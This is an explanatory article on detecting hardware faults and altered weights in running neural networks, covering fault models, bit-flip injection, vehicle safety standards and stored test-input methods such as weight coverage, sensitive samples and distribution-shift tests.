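# Self-testing and fault detection in running neural networks without a fixed fault model

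## What a fault is, and why trained networks have no fixed list of them

Self-testing means that a machine checks its own working while it is in service. Chips in cars and medical equipment routinely run stored tests when the power comes on and at intervals afterwards, and compare their responses with those of a sound chip. Neural networks, the trained programs behind image recognition and chatbots, now do work in which an unnoticed breakdown matters just as much, such as spotting obstacles on a railway line or estimating the charge left in a car's battery. Their operators would like the same assurance but cannot get it in quite the same way, because a chip test starts from an agreed list of the ways in which the chip can break, and nobody has such a list for the behaviour of a trained network. Most of the methods that engineers use instead rely on finding something else to compare.

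A neural network is, in effect, a long calculation. Its input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, passes through a series of layers made up of small units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. The last layer gives a score for each possible answer. During training, an algorithm works through many examples and gradually adjusts the weights until the network's answers fit the examples as closely as possible. Running the trained network on a new input is called inference. The weights do not change during inference, so a network in service should give the same photograph the same scores as it did last month, apart from small rounding differences.

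### From fault to failure

Engineers who study dependable computers distinguish between failures, errors and faults. Most use the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the proven or supposed cause of an error.

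Suppose a charged particle strikes the memory that holds a network's weights and flips a bit from 0 to 1. The flipped bit is the fault. One could call the particle the fault instead, but for someone testing the network, the problem starts with the bit. Whenever the network uses that weight, the units that depend on it compute wrong activations, which are called errors. If the errors reach the output and the network fails to detect a pedestrian, that is called a failure.

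The chain often stops early. A fault can lie dormant, as when the damaged weight multiplies a value that is zero for the current photograph. Many errors also never change the network's final answer. Engineers call this masking, and it happens readily in networks. A common type of unit replaces every negative sum with zero, so an incorrect sum of −3.4 yields the same activation as the correct sum of −3.0. Only the highest output score determines the label, so a picture whose "cat" score slips from 0.92 to 0.90 is still labeled a cat.

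Silent data corruption occurs when hardware computes or stores a wrong value and raises no error signal. Unlike a crash, a multiplication that returns the wrong product can go unnoticed. Operators of large data centres have documented processors with such faults in their own fleets.

The failure of a component is also a fault in the system around it, as Kochte and Wunderlich (2017) point out in *Self-Test and Diagnosis for Self-Aware Systems*, a survey of chip self-tests. The missed pedestrian is a failure of the network and a fault in the car's braking system. These terms are not used consistently, however. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows a software-engineering standard that nearly reverses the order of fault and error, so that an error may be a human mistake and a fault is the resulting defect in the program. The 2004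 order fits a network that runs on physical memory better, because the cause is so often a physical event rather than a human mistake.

### What a fault model buys

The number of possible physical defects in a circuit is infinite, according to *Fault Modeling*, a university lecture (Malaiya, 2020), so testers ignore the physical causes and list simpler faults instead. For example, an AND gate has two inputs, A and B, and an output, C, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Testers assume that exactly one of these three wires is stuck at 0 or 1. This gives six possible "stuck-at" faults, and the list of them is a fault model.

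*Fault Modeling*, a set of lecture slides from National Tsing Hua University, checks each of the six faults against the four possible inputs. An input detects a fault if the faulty gate gives a different output from a fault-free gate.

| Input (A, B) | Correct output | Faults that change the output |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | C stuck at 1 |
| 01 | 0 | A stuck at 1, C stuck at 1 |
| 10 | 0 | B stuck at 1, C stuck at 1 |
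| 11 | 1 | A stuck at 0, B stuck at 0, C stuck at 0 |

The inputs 11, 01 and 10 together detect all six faults, and 00 adds nothing. Fault coverage is the share of the listed faults that a set of tests detects, so these three inputs have 100% coverage. Without 10, they miss one fault (B stuck at 1), and coverage falls to 83%. A manufacturer can set a minimum coverage. According to the slides, 95% is a typical minimum for stuck-at faults, and IBM asks for more than 99.9%. Engineers can also use coverage to compare two sets of tests, or stop testing when it is high enough.

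Assuming that a circuit has only one fault keeps the list of possible faults short. A circuit with 1,000 wires has 2,000 single stuck-at faults, which a computer can easily work through. If any combination of wires can be stuck at once, the number of faulty circuits rises to about 1.3 × 10^477, by Malaiya's count. Testers accept the simplification because it has worked well in practice. The slides cite a four-bit arithmetic unit on which tests for single faults also caught every double fault and most triple ones. They also give results from 1987 for 4,552 chips, of which 1,255 failed the stuck-at tests. Four of the chips that passed (0.121%) had a transistor stuck open, a kind of defect that is not on the stuck-at list.

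Coverage of 100% therefore means only that the tests detect every fault on the list, so it is only as useful as the list. Some listed faults are undetectable in principle. If a gate is redundant, a fault in it may change no output for any input, and the designer can then delete the gate. Both the table and any proof that a fault is undetectable depend on the second column, which gives the correct output of an AND gate for all four possible inputs.

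### Why the list stops at the network's behaviour

Chip engineers noticed early that it is hard to say what counts as a bug in a trained network. *When AI Goes Awry*, a Semiconductor Engineering article that Design & Reuse carried under the date March 2018, quotes people in the industry on the problem. Yosinori Watanabe of Cadence, which makes chip-design software, said that the definition of a bug changes when an algorithm is statistical, and that one sometimes cannot single out a particular output as a bug. Gordon Cooper of Synopsys said that when a trained network goes wrong, one can trace only so much back to a line of code. Norman Chang of ANSYS called debugging an unsolved problem, and Jeff Welser of IBM Research said there was no good answer yet. Watanabe suggested setting limits on acceptable behaviour in advance, though according to the article these limits are not always simple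 to understand.

Part of that complaint is out of date. The tools are better, and Watanabe's remark that such algorithms evolve in the field fits only some of them, since most deployed networks change only when somebody installs an update. Its main point still holds. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a technical report from a Berlin testing firm, gives the example of a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs and labels one cat a dog. A programmer cannot find the place in the code where it went wrong, because the answer comes from many weights whose individual meanings nobody knows. The mistake also doesn't show that the network is defective, since an error rate of one in 10,000 pictures may be fully within the customer's requirements.

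Trained networks have no fixed list of faults because of how people specify what a network should do. Instead of writing a rule for every possible photograph, they collect examples with the right answers attached and use these as the specification. The examples cover very few of the possible inputs. A handwritten digit in the usual test format has 784 pixels with 256 shades each, which allows about 10^1,888 different pictures, while the best-known collection of such digits holds 70,000. Malaiya advises exhaustive testing for a circuit without a fault model, but a network has too many possible inputs to test them all.

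For a picture outside the collection, testing requires some way to decide whether the answer is right, which software testers call a test oracle. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) describes the lack of an oracle as a central challenge in testing machine-learning components, and avoids the problem by choosing a task with exact solutions. A program called a model checker computes the true value of every state and action, and the tester compares a language model's explanations with those values. Most tasks that people give to networks have no model checker to compute the right answers.

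*Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem* (Guerriero, 2020) compared two substitutes for true labels on a small network that reads handwritten digits. Each trial used 20,000 tests, with the true labels held back to measure the substitutes' errors. The network was right about 96.0% of the time. The first substitute was a set of rules, some written by hand and others extracted from the training data and the network's own scores. It underestimated accuracy by 3.78 percentage points on average because it marked some correct answers as wrong. The second, a majority vote among three networks, overestimated accuracy by 2.58 points. Networks trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, which the vote then counts as correct. Guerriero prefers the rules because underestimating reliability is safer. Both errors are a problem for fault detection, since damage that lowers accuracy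 by one or two points is smaller than either.

Even with perfect labels, a drop in accuracy does not prove that a network is faulty, because accuracy also depends on the mix of inputs. Wiesbrock gives the example of a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a set of 100 cats and 900 dogs. At the ratio of cats to dogs that Wiesbrock gives for Germany, four to three, it is 90.7%. If accuracy in service falls from 94% to 86%, an observer therefore cannot tell from that alone whether a memory chip is failing or users are sending more pictures of dogs. Wiesbrock recommends building test sets that match real-world frequencies. This is good advice for approving a network, but it helps less afterwards, when the tester does not control the mix of inputs.

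Updates also make faults harder to identify. The people responsible for a network retrain or replace it, and they intend the new version to give different answers. From the outside, an approved update and a fault both appear as changed behaviour. An AND gate doesn't have this problem because its truth table never changes.

### The hardware does have fault models

Hardware engineers can fairly object that a trained network does have a fixed list of faults, because its weights are stored as bits and any bit can flip or stick at 0 or 1. *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) builds a complete fault model on this basis. It identifies each fault by the layer, the connection within the layer, the bit within that connection's weight, and the value at which the bit sticks. With 32 bits per weight and two values per bit, each connection has 64 possible faults.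 One layer of LeNet, a small digit-reading network, has 3,211,264 connections and therefore 205,520,896 possible faults.

Nobody can try them all, so Ruospo and colleagues draw a random sample. For a population of N faults, the number n that one must inject is

n = N / (1 + e² · (N − 1) / (t² · p · (1 − p)))

where e is the margin of error, t comes from the confidence level, and p is the expected share of harmful faults, which one sets to 0.5 when it is unknown. For a margin of 1% and a confidence of 95% (t = 1.96), n approaches 9,604 and goes no higher, however large N becomes. The procedure is plain. The experimenters run the sound network on a set of pictures and record its answers, insert one fault, run the same pictures again, compare, remove the fault, and go on to the next. A fault that makes no difference is masked. If the score of the top answer moves by less than 5%, the fault is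 safe, and if the score moves further or the answer itself changes, it is unsafe.

All the unsafe faults were in the exponent, the eight bits of a 32-bit weight that set its scale. Faults in the sign bit and in the mantissa, the 23 bits that hold the weight's digits, were either masked or safe. The size of the change each flip causes explains most of this. Flipping the last mantissa bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping its highest exponent bit turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10^38. Most single-bit faults in a weight of this format therefore cause no harm that the experiment could detect.

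Ruospo and colleagues used only 37 digits for LeNet and seven photographs for YOLO, an object detector, so that they could test more faults. A fault that is masked on those 37 digits may change the output on another. Their YOLO results suggest that the choice of picture matters. Far more faults were harmful on one crowded photograph than on the others, and with a fault inserted, YOLO reported a single sheep there instead of several horses.

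Exactly half of the faults on such a list have no effect on a given set of weights, since a bit that already holds 0 doesn't change if it sticks at 0. These faults are dormant until an update tries to write the opposite value to the same bit. Ruospo and colleagues argue more broadly that each network needs its own analysis and that any change to it, even a small adjustment of weights, could overturn the earlier result. They found that faults in LeNet's early, feature-extracting layers did more harm than faults in its later ones, but could not find the same pattern in YOLO.

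They also regard the choice of fault model as an open question, even for hardware. Injecting faults into a software copy of a network is convenient but only roughly reproduces what a damaged chip does. Many memories have error-correcting codes that repair a single flipped bit, so the remaining faults involve several bits at once, in practically endless combinations. More realistic patterns of damage depend on the particular chip and how it schedules its work, so they do not transfer to another chip.

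On balance, the objection holds only for the memory. An engineer can list 205 million ways in which one layer's storage may break and estimate what share of them does harm. But the only general method for finding out which answers a given fault will spoil is still to insert it and run the network on whatever pictures are available. The list also leaves out many wrong answers, because they occur when every stored bit is correct.

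### How the car industry divides the problem

Carmakers have had to document this difference, and Khlaaf explains the reasoning behind it. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates that engineers have measured and can add up, whereas software fails systematically. The cause is in the design, so the same failure occurs every time the conditions recur until someone changes the design. She argues that methods which count random part failures reveal little about trained networks, whose worst problems are systematic.

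*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains what each of three vehicle safety standards covers. ISO 26262, the main one, covers malfunctions caused by random hardware faults or systematic faults in a vehicle's electronics. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but are still not good enough. Its term for these shortcomings is "functional insufficiencies", which are either performance limits (such as a camera that cannot cope with glare) or gaps in the specification. The conditions under which they become dangerous are called "triggering conditions". ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and is meant for use with the other two. ISO (2024) gives its scope as the risk from output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements, so it covers both malfunctions and insufficiencies in those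 elements. In practice, the trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while an ordinary program that prepares its input remains under ISO 26262. By February 2026, ISO had already marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

Skoglund and colleagues apply the standards to a network that estimates a battery's state of charge. An estimate that is too low can lead to overcharging and, in the worst case, uncontrollable overheating. Their design adds a simple non-AI monitor that tracks voltage and temperature and can block the estimate. The design is attractive because the monitor works regardless of why the estimate is wrong. But they note that the monitor must be able to step in for every way the network can fail, or else the network keeps some of the responsibility. One failure they list is a signal stuck within its valid range. For example, an estimate frozen at 60% looks reasonable at any one moment.

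The boundary between the standards is not sharp. If a network misses pedestrians at night because its training set had too few night-time pictures, this is both an insufficiency of performance and a systematic fault, made during development, that only a new design will remove. The two descriptions lead to different documentation and different tests, but under either one the problem will never show up as a broken part.

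### Integrity checks and correctness checks

A similar distinction, between integrity and correctness, is the most useful one for classifying methods for running networks. An integrity check tests whether the network still computes what it computed when its owners approved it, while a correctness check tests whether an answer is right for the task. An integrity check is more practical because it needs no oracle, since the approved network supplies the expected response. However, it can't detect mistakes that the approved network already made. Avižienis and colleagues define integrity as the "absence of improper system alterations", so an approved update doesn't violate integrity, but someone must renew the reference after each one. Software testing has the same distinction. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026), on tests that language models write, notes that a regression test, which guards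 a program against unwanted change, may treat the existing program as a trustworthy source of expected behaviour. A test written from a specification has no such source.

Two cases put some strain on the distinction.

In the first, a weight has changed but no answer has. An integrity check raises an alarm because a checksum, a short number computed from all the stored weights, no longer matches. A second integrity check, which runs stored pictures through the network and compares the answers with the old ones, detects no change. Both checks worked correctly, because "what it computed when it was approved" can mean the same numbers in memory or the same answers at the output, and masking lets the numbers change while the answers stay the same. Either way, the network has a fault but has not failed.

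There are still two good reasons to heed the checksum. First, the claim that no answer is different has been checked only on the pictures somebody has tried, whereas a designer who deletes a redundant gate has a proof that covers every input. Second, harmless faults accumulate. But an operator who takes a cheap sensor out of service for every flipped mantissa bit will soon have no sensor. A false alarm rate is the share of sound cases that a detector reports as faulty, so it means little until we know what counts as sound. A report of a masked fault, for example, is a false alarm if a network counts as sound whenever its answers are unchanged, and a correct detection otherwise.

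In the second case the network is exactly as its owners approved it, but it meets a scene unlike anything in its training set, such as an overturned lorry with its white roof facing the camera. Every integrity check correctly passes, yet if the network overlooks the lorry, the service may still have failed. The definitions of 2004 allow for this, since a service can also fail because its specification did not describe the function adequately, and a specification made of examples always leaves some cases out. Whether one overlooked lorry counts as a failure depends on what was promised. It does if the promise covered each answer, but if the customer accepted a rate of one miss in 10,000, only many answers together can break the promise. The network may also get the lorry right, so an unfamiliar scene is a reason for caution but not proof of a mistake. Only a correctness check can establish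 whether the answer is right, and on an open road there is no oracle to run it with. The methods for this case therefore use signs that an answer is doubtful.

### Periodic and concurrent tests

Tests can also be usefully divided by when they run. A periodic test runs at intervals, between user requests or in place of them, on inputs chosen for testing. A concurrent test works on the users' own requests while the system processes them. Kochte and Wunderlich sort chip self-tests this way, and list tests that run at power-on or on demand alongside the periodic ones. In their example, a car's control unit tests itself when it starts and again during operation, and its critical parts also carry codes that reveal errors as they occur.

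Periodic tests leave a delay between the appearance of a fault and its detection, called detection latency. If a test runs once an hour and catches a given fault, the fault will have been active for half an hour on average, and every answer in that time will have gone out unchecked. Faults that come and go may appear and disappear between two tests and be missed. The test also interrupts the service unless other hardware can take over the work. A concurrent test has almost no latency, but it adds work to every request. Kochte and Wunderlich put the extra chip area for checking a circuit against a second one of different design at about 120% of the original circuit, and they mention checks tailored to particular calculations that have much less overhead.

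Kochte and Wunderlich argue that even a good concurrent test does not make periodic testing unnecessary. A concurrent test exercises only the parts of the hardware that current requests use, so faults can accumulate undetected in the rest. Faults can also accumulate in the checking circuit, and a broken checker that never raises an alarm looks the same as a working one that has found no errors. Only an input designed to trigger an alarm can distinguish them.

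Periodic and concurrent tests of neural networks also differ in where the input comes from, which affects what they can detect. In a periodic test, the engineer chooses the input, so they can record the fault-free network's response beforehand and look for inputs that are especially likely to reveal damage. In a concurrent test, the input comes from outside and has no recorded response, so the check has to rely on something that should hold for any input, such as a sum that must be the same when computed in two ways or a range that an activation should never leave.

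## Stored test inputs that reveal changed weights

A stored input reveals a damaged weight only if that weight affects the network's output for that input. In most networks, many weights have no effect on the output for a given picture, so a periodic test needs a set of inputs that together exercise as many weights as possible. *On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2019) replaces fault coverage with a count of the weights that affect the output for at least one test input, so nobody has to list the ways a weight can go wrong.

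The method is meant for a company that buys a trained network as a finished component. The buyer usually can't read the network's weights, because the vendor wants to keep them secret, so it can't compute a checksum. Instead, the vendor sends a few encrypted test images along with the original network's outputs for them. The buyer runs the images through its copy and compares the outputs. If any output differs, the network has changed since it left the vendor.

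### Counting weights instead of faults

The gradient of an output with respect to a weight is the rate at which the output changes as the weight changes. If the gradient is 4, raising the weight by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.04. If it is zero, a very small change to the weight has no effect. Luo and colleagues count a weight as covered by an input if its gradient for that input is not zero. For a set of inputs X, the coverage is

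VC(X) = (number of weights with a non-zero gradient for at least one input in X) / (number of all weights)

The count also includes biases, the constants that units add to their sums. Some networks use smooth functions whose gradients become tiny but never reach zero. In these networks, a weight or bias counts only if its gradient exceeds a small threshold.

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is small enough to work through by hand:

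h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
y = 2·h1 + 3·h2

Four of the network's six weights connect the inputs to the hidden units, and the other two connect the hidden units to the output. The table gives the gradient of y with respect to each weight for four inputs (x1, x2).

| Weight | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1 (+1) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| x2 to h1 (−1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
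| x1 to h2 (−1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| x2 to h2 (+1) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| h1 to y (2) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| h2 to y (3) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the input (1, 0), h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. The weights into and out of h2 don't affect the output, and neither does the weight from x2 to h1, because x2 is 0. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) together cover four of the six weights. The inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) cover all six.

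The first pair also shows why activating every unit at some point is not enough. Each input and hidden unit is non-zero in at least one test, but x2 and h1 are never non-zero in the same test, so the weight between them never affects the output. Luo and colleagues compared their tests with tests designed to cover units, using a network that sorts small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. They simulated an attacker who changes one parameter by a large amount. Ten tests designed to cover units detected 42.2% of these attacks, while ten designed to cover weights and biases detected 81.0%.

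The first test images come from the training set because training has fitted the weights to those images. On average, one training image covered 36% of the CIFAR-10 network's parameters, while an image of random noise covered 12%. A greedy program selects the image that covers the most parameters, then repeatedly adds the image that covers the most parameters not yet covered. Twenty images covered 82% of the parameters, and going from 20 to 10,000 images added only four percentage points. About 8% of the parameters had no effect on the output for any training image.

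To reach the remainder, Luo and colleagues generate new images. They take the part of the network that consists of uncovered parameters and start with ten blank images, one for each class. A program then adjusts the pixels step by step until this partial network assigns each image to its intended class. Each step is

x ← x − η · ∇ₓJ(x, class)

where J measures how far the output is from the intended class and η is the step size. Ordinary training uses the same procedure but adjusts the weights and leaves the image alone. The idea is that a picture which part of a network classifies correctly probably contains features that this part responds to. A generated 0 from the digit-reading network, for instance, has a recognisable ring in it. Generated images can eventually cover almost every parameter, but they start slowly (ten of them cover 66%, against 78% for ten training images). The combined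 method therefore starts with training images and switches when generated ones begin to add more per test. With 30 images it covers 92%, and at one byte per colour value they take up about 92 kilobytes.

Luo and colleagues then altered the parameters of the CIFAR-10 network and a digit-reading network 10,000 times in each of three ways: one large change, many small malicious changes, or random changes. On the CIFAR-10 network, ten tests detected 80 to 82% of the alterations, 30 detected 91 to 94%, and 50 detected 95 to 97%. The detection rates for ten and 30 tests are close to the share of parameters those tests covered, which is good evidence that this share is a useful measure.

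### Where the gradient misleads

A gradient only describes the effect of small changes, and a flipped bit often makes a large one. Suppose the sign bit of the weight from x1 to h2 flips, changing the weight from −1 to +1. For the input (1, 0), the weight's gradient was zero, so the criterion counts the weight as uncovered. But the flip changes h2 from 0 to max(0, 1) = 1, and y rises from 2 to 5, so the test easily detects the fault. The gradient was zero because h2 was off and a slightly different weight would have left it off, but the flip was large enough to switch it on.

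The criterion can also overstate how many faults the tests will detect. In the small network, (2, 1) and (1, 2) detect any change to a single weight if the tester compares the exact value of y. Many testers compare only the winning label. *AI Eye Charts* (Porsia, Ruospo and Sanchez, 2024), a survey of test-image methods, lists the method of Luo and colleagues among those that compare predictions. Even when a weight has a non-zero gradient, a change to it can shift the scores too little to change the label. Several changes can also cancel out. If the weight from x1 to h1 rises from 1 to 1.5 and the weight from x2 to h1 falls from −1 to −2, then (2, 1) still gives 1.5·2 − 2·1 = 1 for h1, and y is still 2. The input (1, 2) leaves h1 at zero, as before. Both tests pass with 100% of the weights covered, although the damaged network now outputs 3 instead of 2 for the input (1, 0).

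The single-fault assumption has the same limit for chips, where long experience supports it, but nobody has collected comparable evidence for neural networks.

### Making small changes visible

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) looks for inputs that make a gradient as large as possible, rather than checking whether it is zero. The method is for customers who upload a network to a cloud provider and want to know whether the provider is still running it. A dishonest provider could return the original network's checksum while running a cheaper copy, so the customer can only send inputs and examine the answers.

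Let W be the weights and Δw an unknown change to them. The best test input is the one that maximises the squared difference between f(W + Δw, x) and f(W, x). For small changes, this difference is roughly the gradient multiplied by Δw. Since the customer doesn't know Δw, He and colleagues drop it and maximise the sum of the squared gradients over all outputs:

S(x) = Σᵢ ‖∂fᵢ(W, x)/∂W‖²

In the small network, S is 2² + 1² = 5 for the input (1, 0) and 4² + 2² + 1² = 21 for (2, 1), so (2, 1) is the more sensitive test. For a real network, a program starts with an ordinary photograph and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase S. It stops before the changes become noticeable, because a provider that recognised a test image could use the original network to answer it. He et al. call the adjusted photographs "sensitive samples".

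Without Δw, a large S makes a random change likely to show up, but it can't guarantee that a particular one will. The two cancelling changes in the small network, +0.5 and −1, are invisible at (2, 1) because multiplying them by their gradients, 4 and 2, gives products that add up to zero.

Inactive units remain a problem because the weights leading out of them have zero gradients, however sensitive the image is to changes in other weights. He and colleagues therefore generate many sensitive samples and keep a few that together activate as many units as possible, using the same kind of greedy selection as Luo and colleagues.

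He and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of alteration: a face recogniser with a hidden trigger that made it identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as the same man, a traffic-sign network retrained to misread stop signs, a copy compressed to a quarter of its size, and a small network with arbitrary weight changes. Fewer than ten samples detected over 99% of the alterations, even when the provider returned only the winning label. Fewer than three were enough when it returned scores or several labels. These are impressive results for so few stored samples. However, the researchers computed S only for the weights of the last layer, reasoning that every known attack changed that layer. That assumption is reasonable for attacks, but memory faults can occur in any layer.

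### Counting only the damage that lowers accuracy

A test that covers every weight doesn't distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones. *A Self-Test Framework for Detecting Fault-induced Accuracy Drop in Neural Network Accelerators* (Meng, Hosseini and Yang, 2021) instead targets faults that make the network less accurate. An accelerator is a chip built for neural network arithmetic, and the one in this paper is meant for small devices that are too constrained to include extra checking hardware.

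Meng and colleagues choose test images by damaging the network in simulation and recording which images it then labels differently. They use three kinds of damage. Random faults flip bits anywhere in the weights, worst-case faults flip only the most significant bit of selected weights, and drift multiplies each weight by a random factor, as happens in some newer types of memory. The sensitivity of an image to one kind of damage is the share of damaged networks that give it a different label. A good general test image should be sensitive to all three kinds, so they add up its three sensitivities and subtract their standard deviation. An image with a sensitivity of 0.6 to each kind scores 1.8. One with sensitivities of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.1 has the same sum but scores about 1.34, because its sensitivities vary and it would miss most cases of the third kind.

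In service, the accelerator runs the highest-scoring images at intervals. If even one label changes, the test reports a fault. It then runs five more images to estimate how bad the damage is, and checks where each new label ranked in the undamaged network's output. After slight damage, a cat image usually gets the label that was originally the network's second choice, such as dog. Severe damage makes the answers closer to random guesses, so the cat may be labelled as a bird, which was originally the fifth choice. The severity score is the mean of these original ranks plus their standard deviation. If all five new labels were originally second choices, the score is 2. If their original ranks were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, it is about 9. The operator uses these ranks to infer the loss of accuracy without measuring accuracy in service.

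Meng and colleagues used 1,680 simulated patterns of damage to choose the test images and another 540 to evaluate them. Their two CIFAR-10 networks, with 8- to 16-bit weights, were Cifar-Net, which was 78.28% accurate, and VGG-16, which was 99.32% accurate, a surprisingly high figure for that network. On VGG-16, the share of damaged networks that the test missed fell from 5% with five images to 2% with 20. They recommend 15 as a compromise, though their complete procedure uses 30 images, or about 92 kilobytes. Its severity estimates were sensible at the extremes. It rated all networks with 0.05% of faults as slightly damaged, and most with over 1% as moderately or severely damaged. It was less successful at diagnosing the kind of fault, identifying the right one of three in 61% of cases for Cifar-Net and 59% for VGG-16. For Cifar-Net, it mistook 46% of random faults for drift.

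Meng and colleagues count mistakes in a way that doesn't quite fit their aim. On Cifar-Net, the test needed 20 images to keep misses low when 0.01% of the bits had flipped. They say this doesn't show that the images are insensitive to a drop in accuracy, because accuracy barely falls at that rate. If so, the faults that the test does detect at that rate are nearly harmless too, and an operator who cares only about accuracy would call them false alarms. They report how often the test misses a damaged network, but not how often it flags one that is still as accurate as before.

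### Pictures that the network finds hard

Simulating hundreds of damaged networks takes a lot of computing, and the images it selects depend on the kinds of damage simulated. It takes less computing to select images near a decision boundary, where the network almost gives a different answer. If an image scores 0.98 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog", a fault has to change the scores a lot to change the label, but if the scores are 0.31 and 0.30, an error of 0.02 may be enough.

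*Safety Grading in DNNs. Innovation in Verification* (Murphy, 2024) reviews a paper from Intel and the University of Texas at Dallas that used such pictures to test a systolic array. This is a grid of small multipliers, each of which multiplies an input by a weight, adds the product to a running total and passes the total to its neighbour. The array had 256 rows and 256 columns and ran a network with three hidden layers. Because every layer uses the same grid, one broken multiplier can cause errors in all of them. The engineers compared the highest score for each picture and kept the pictures where that score was lowest.

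For faults that made the array misclassify 5% of images, ten of these hard images gave 100% coverage, while ten random ones gave 25%, since only about one random image in 20 changes its label. Another method from the same paper, which picked images that resembled several classes at once, also reached 100% but needed between 14 and 109 images. Ten digit images of 784 pixels each take less than 8 kilobytes.

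According to Murphy, injected errors in the units that add up products cut accuracy by about 80%, while errors in the multipliers cut it by only about 10%. One of Murphy's co-reviewers regrets that the engineers did not compare their test pictures with the self-tests already built into commercial chips. The other doubts that results from data sets with ten classes carry over to cars or face recognition. The second objection is more serious, because a network with thousands of classes has far more boundaries between classes, and ten pictures can't be near all of them.

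Hard pictures have also revealed faults in other experiments. Porsia and colleagues describe a method by El-Sayed and colleagues for spiking networks, whose units communicate through pulses. The method ranks pictures by the gap in activity between the two most active output units. About 30 of these pictures detected all faults that changed the network's response by more than a set margin.

### One input for a memristor chip

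Ahmed and Tahoori (2023), in *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection*, reduced the number of test inputs to one. Their method tests chips that store weights in memristors, components that can be set to a chosen electrical resistance and keep it without power. The memristors sit at the crossings of a grid of wires called a crossbar. The chip applies inputs as voltages to the rows. Each memristor passes a current equal to the voltage times its conductance (the inverse of its resistance), and the currents add up in the column wires. With voltages of 0.2 and 0.1 and conductances of 3 and 5, the column carries 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which is a unit's weighted sum. The chip therefore multiplies inside the memory, without moving the weights.

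Memristors are less reliable than ordinary memory. Up to 10% of the cells in a crossbar can be stuck at high or low conductance, the conductance of the rest varies with temperature, and reading one cell can disturb its neighbours. The standard memory test writes a value to each cell and reads it back. This takes too long on a large network and erases the weights.

Ahmed and Tahoori's test uses the scores from the network's last layer, one for each class. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, gives 1,000 scores. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of these scores differ from one ordinary picture to the next, so Ahmed and Tahoori build an input for which the undamaged network's scores have μ = 0 and σ = 1. They start with random noise or a stock photograph and adjust the pixels to minimise a quantity such as μ² + (1 − σ)². A test picture made from a photograph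 looks the same as the original to the eye.

While the chip is in service, it runs this picture at intervals and computes the mean and standard deviation of the scores. It then calculates how far they are from 0 and 1 with a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two bell curves simplifies to

D = ln(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2

D is 0 if μ is 0 and σ is 1, and positive otherwise. If a fault raises σ to 1.1 and μ to 0.05, D is about 0.011. The test reports a fault when D reaches a threshold, and Ahmed and Tahoori tried thresholds from 0.0001 down to 0.0000001. If the mean is unchanged, D reaches the highest of these when σ changes by about 1%, and the lowest when σ changes by about 0.03%. The chip doesn't have to store a reference response, because the expected values of μ and σ are always 0 and 1.

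They simulated six ImageNet networks with 3.5 to 44.5 million weights and two networks that label every pixel of an image. For each type and level of damage, they created 1,000 damaged copies. The test detected every copy with random variations in conductance, except in one setting, where it detected 99.9%. It detected 98.6% to 100% of the copies with flipped bits, and the rate was lowest when the fewest bits had flipped. In one set of runs, the detection rate was 99.1% to 99.7% at the highest threshold and 100% at the lowest.

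A lower threshold normally also causes more false alarms, but Ahmed and Tahoori report no false alarm rates in their tables. This matters on memristor chips because the conductances vary slightly even when the chip works well. Ahmed and Tahoori count each such variation as a fault in their experiments. An operator who only wants to know whether the network's answers are still good would need a higher threshold, and the tables do not help in choosing one.

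Reducing 1,000 scores to two numbers also loses information. If a fault swaps the outputs for "cat" and "lorry", the mean and the standard deviation stay the same, and the test passes. A stored copy of the 1,000 scores would reveal the swap and take up only a few kilobytes.

### What "100% coverage" counts

Ahmed and Tahoori conclude that their method improves fault coverage by up to 24 percentage points over earlier methods. Their comparison gives the method of Luo and colleagues a coverage of 76% with generated images and 84% with training images. Luo and colleagues report these same figures as the share of parameters that 30 images of each type cover. They measured fault detection separately and found that 30 tests from the combined method detected over 90% of faults. The 24-point difference therefore compares fault coverage with parameter coverage.

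| Test | What the percentage counts | Result | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Parameters with a non-zero gradient | 92% | 30 |
| Luo and colleagues | Altered networks detected | 91–94% | 30 |
| Meng and colleagues | Damaged VGG-16 networks detected | 98% | 20 |
| Hard pictures, reported by Murphy | Faults that cause 5% misclassification | 100% | 10 |
| Ahmed and Tahoori | Damaged copies detected, flipped bits | 98.6–100% | 1 |

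In the same comparison, Ahmed and Tahoori give a storage figure of 0.0123 megabytes, which is right for one CIFAR-10 picture at four bytes per colour value. But their main results are for ImageNet networks, whose pictures usually measure 224 by 224 pixels and would take about 0.6 megabytes each. They also recommend at least 20 classes for a reliable estimate of the mean and standard deviation, but CIFAR-10 has ten.

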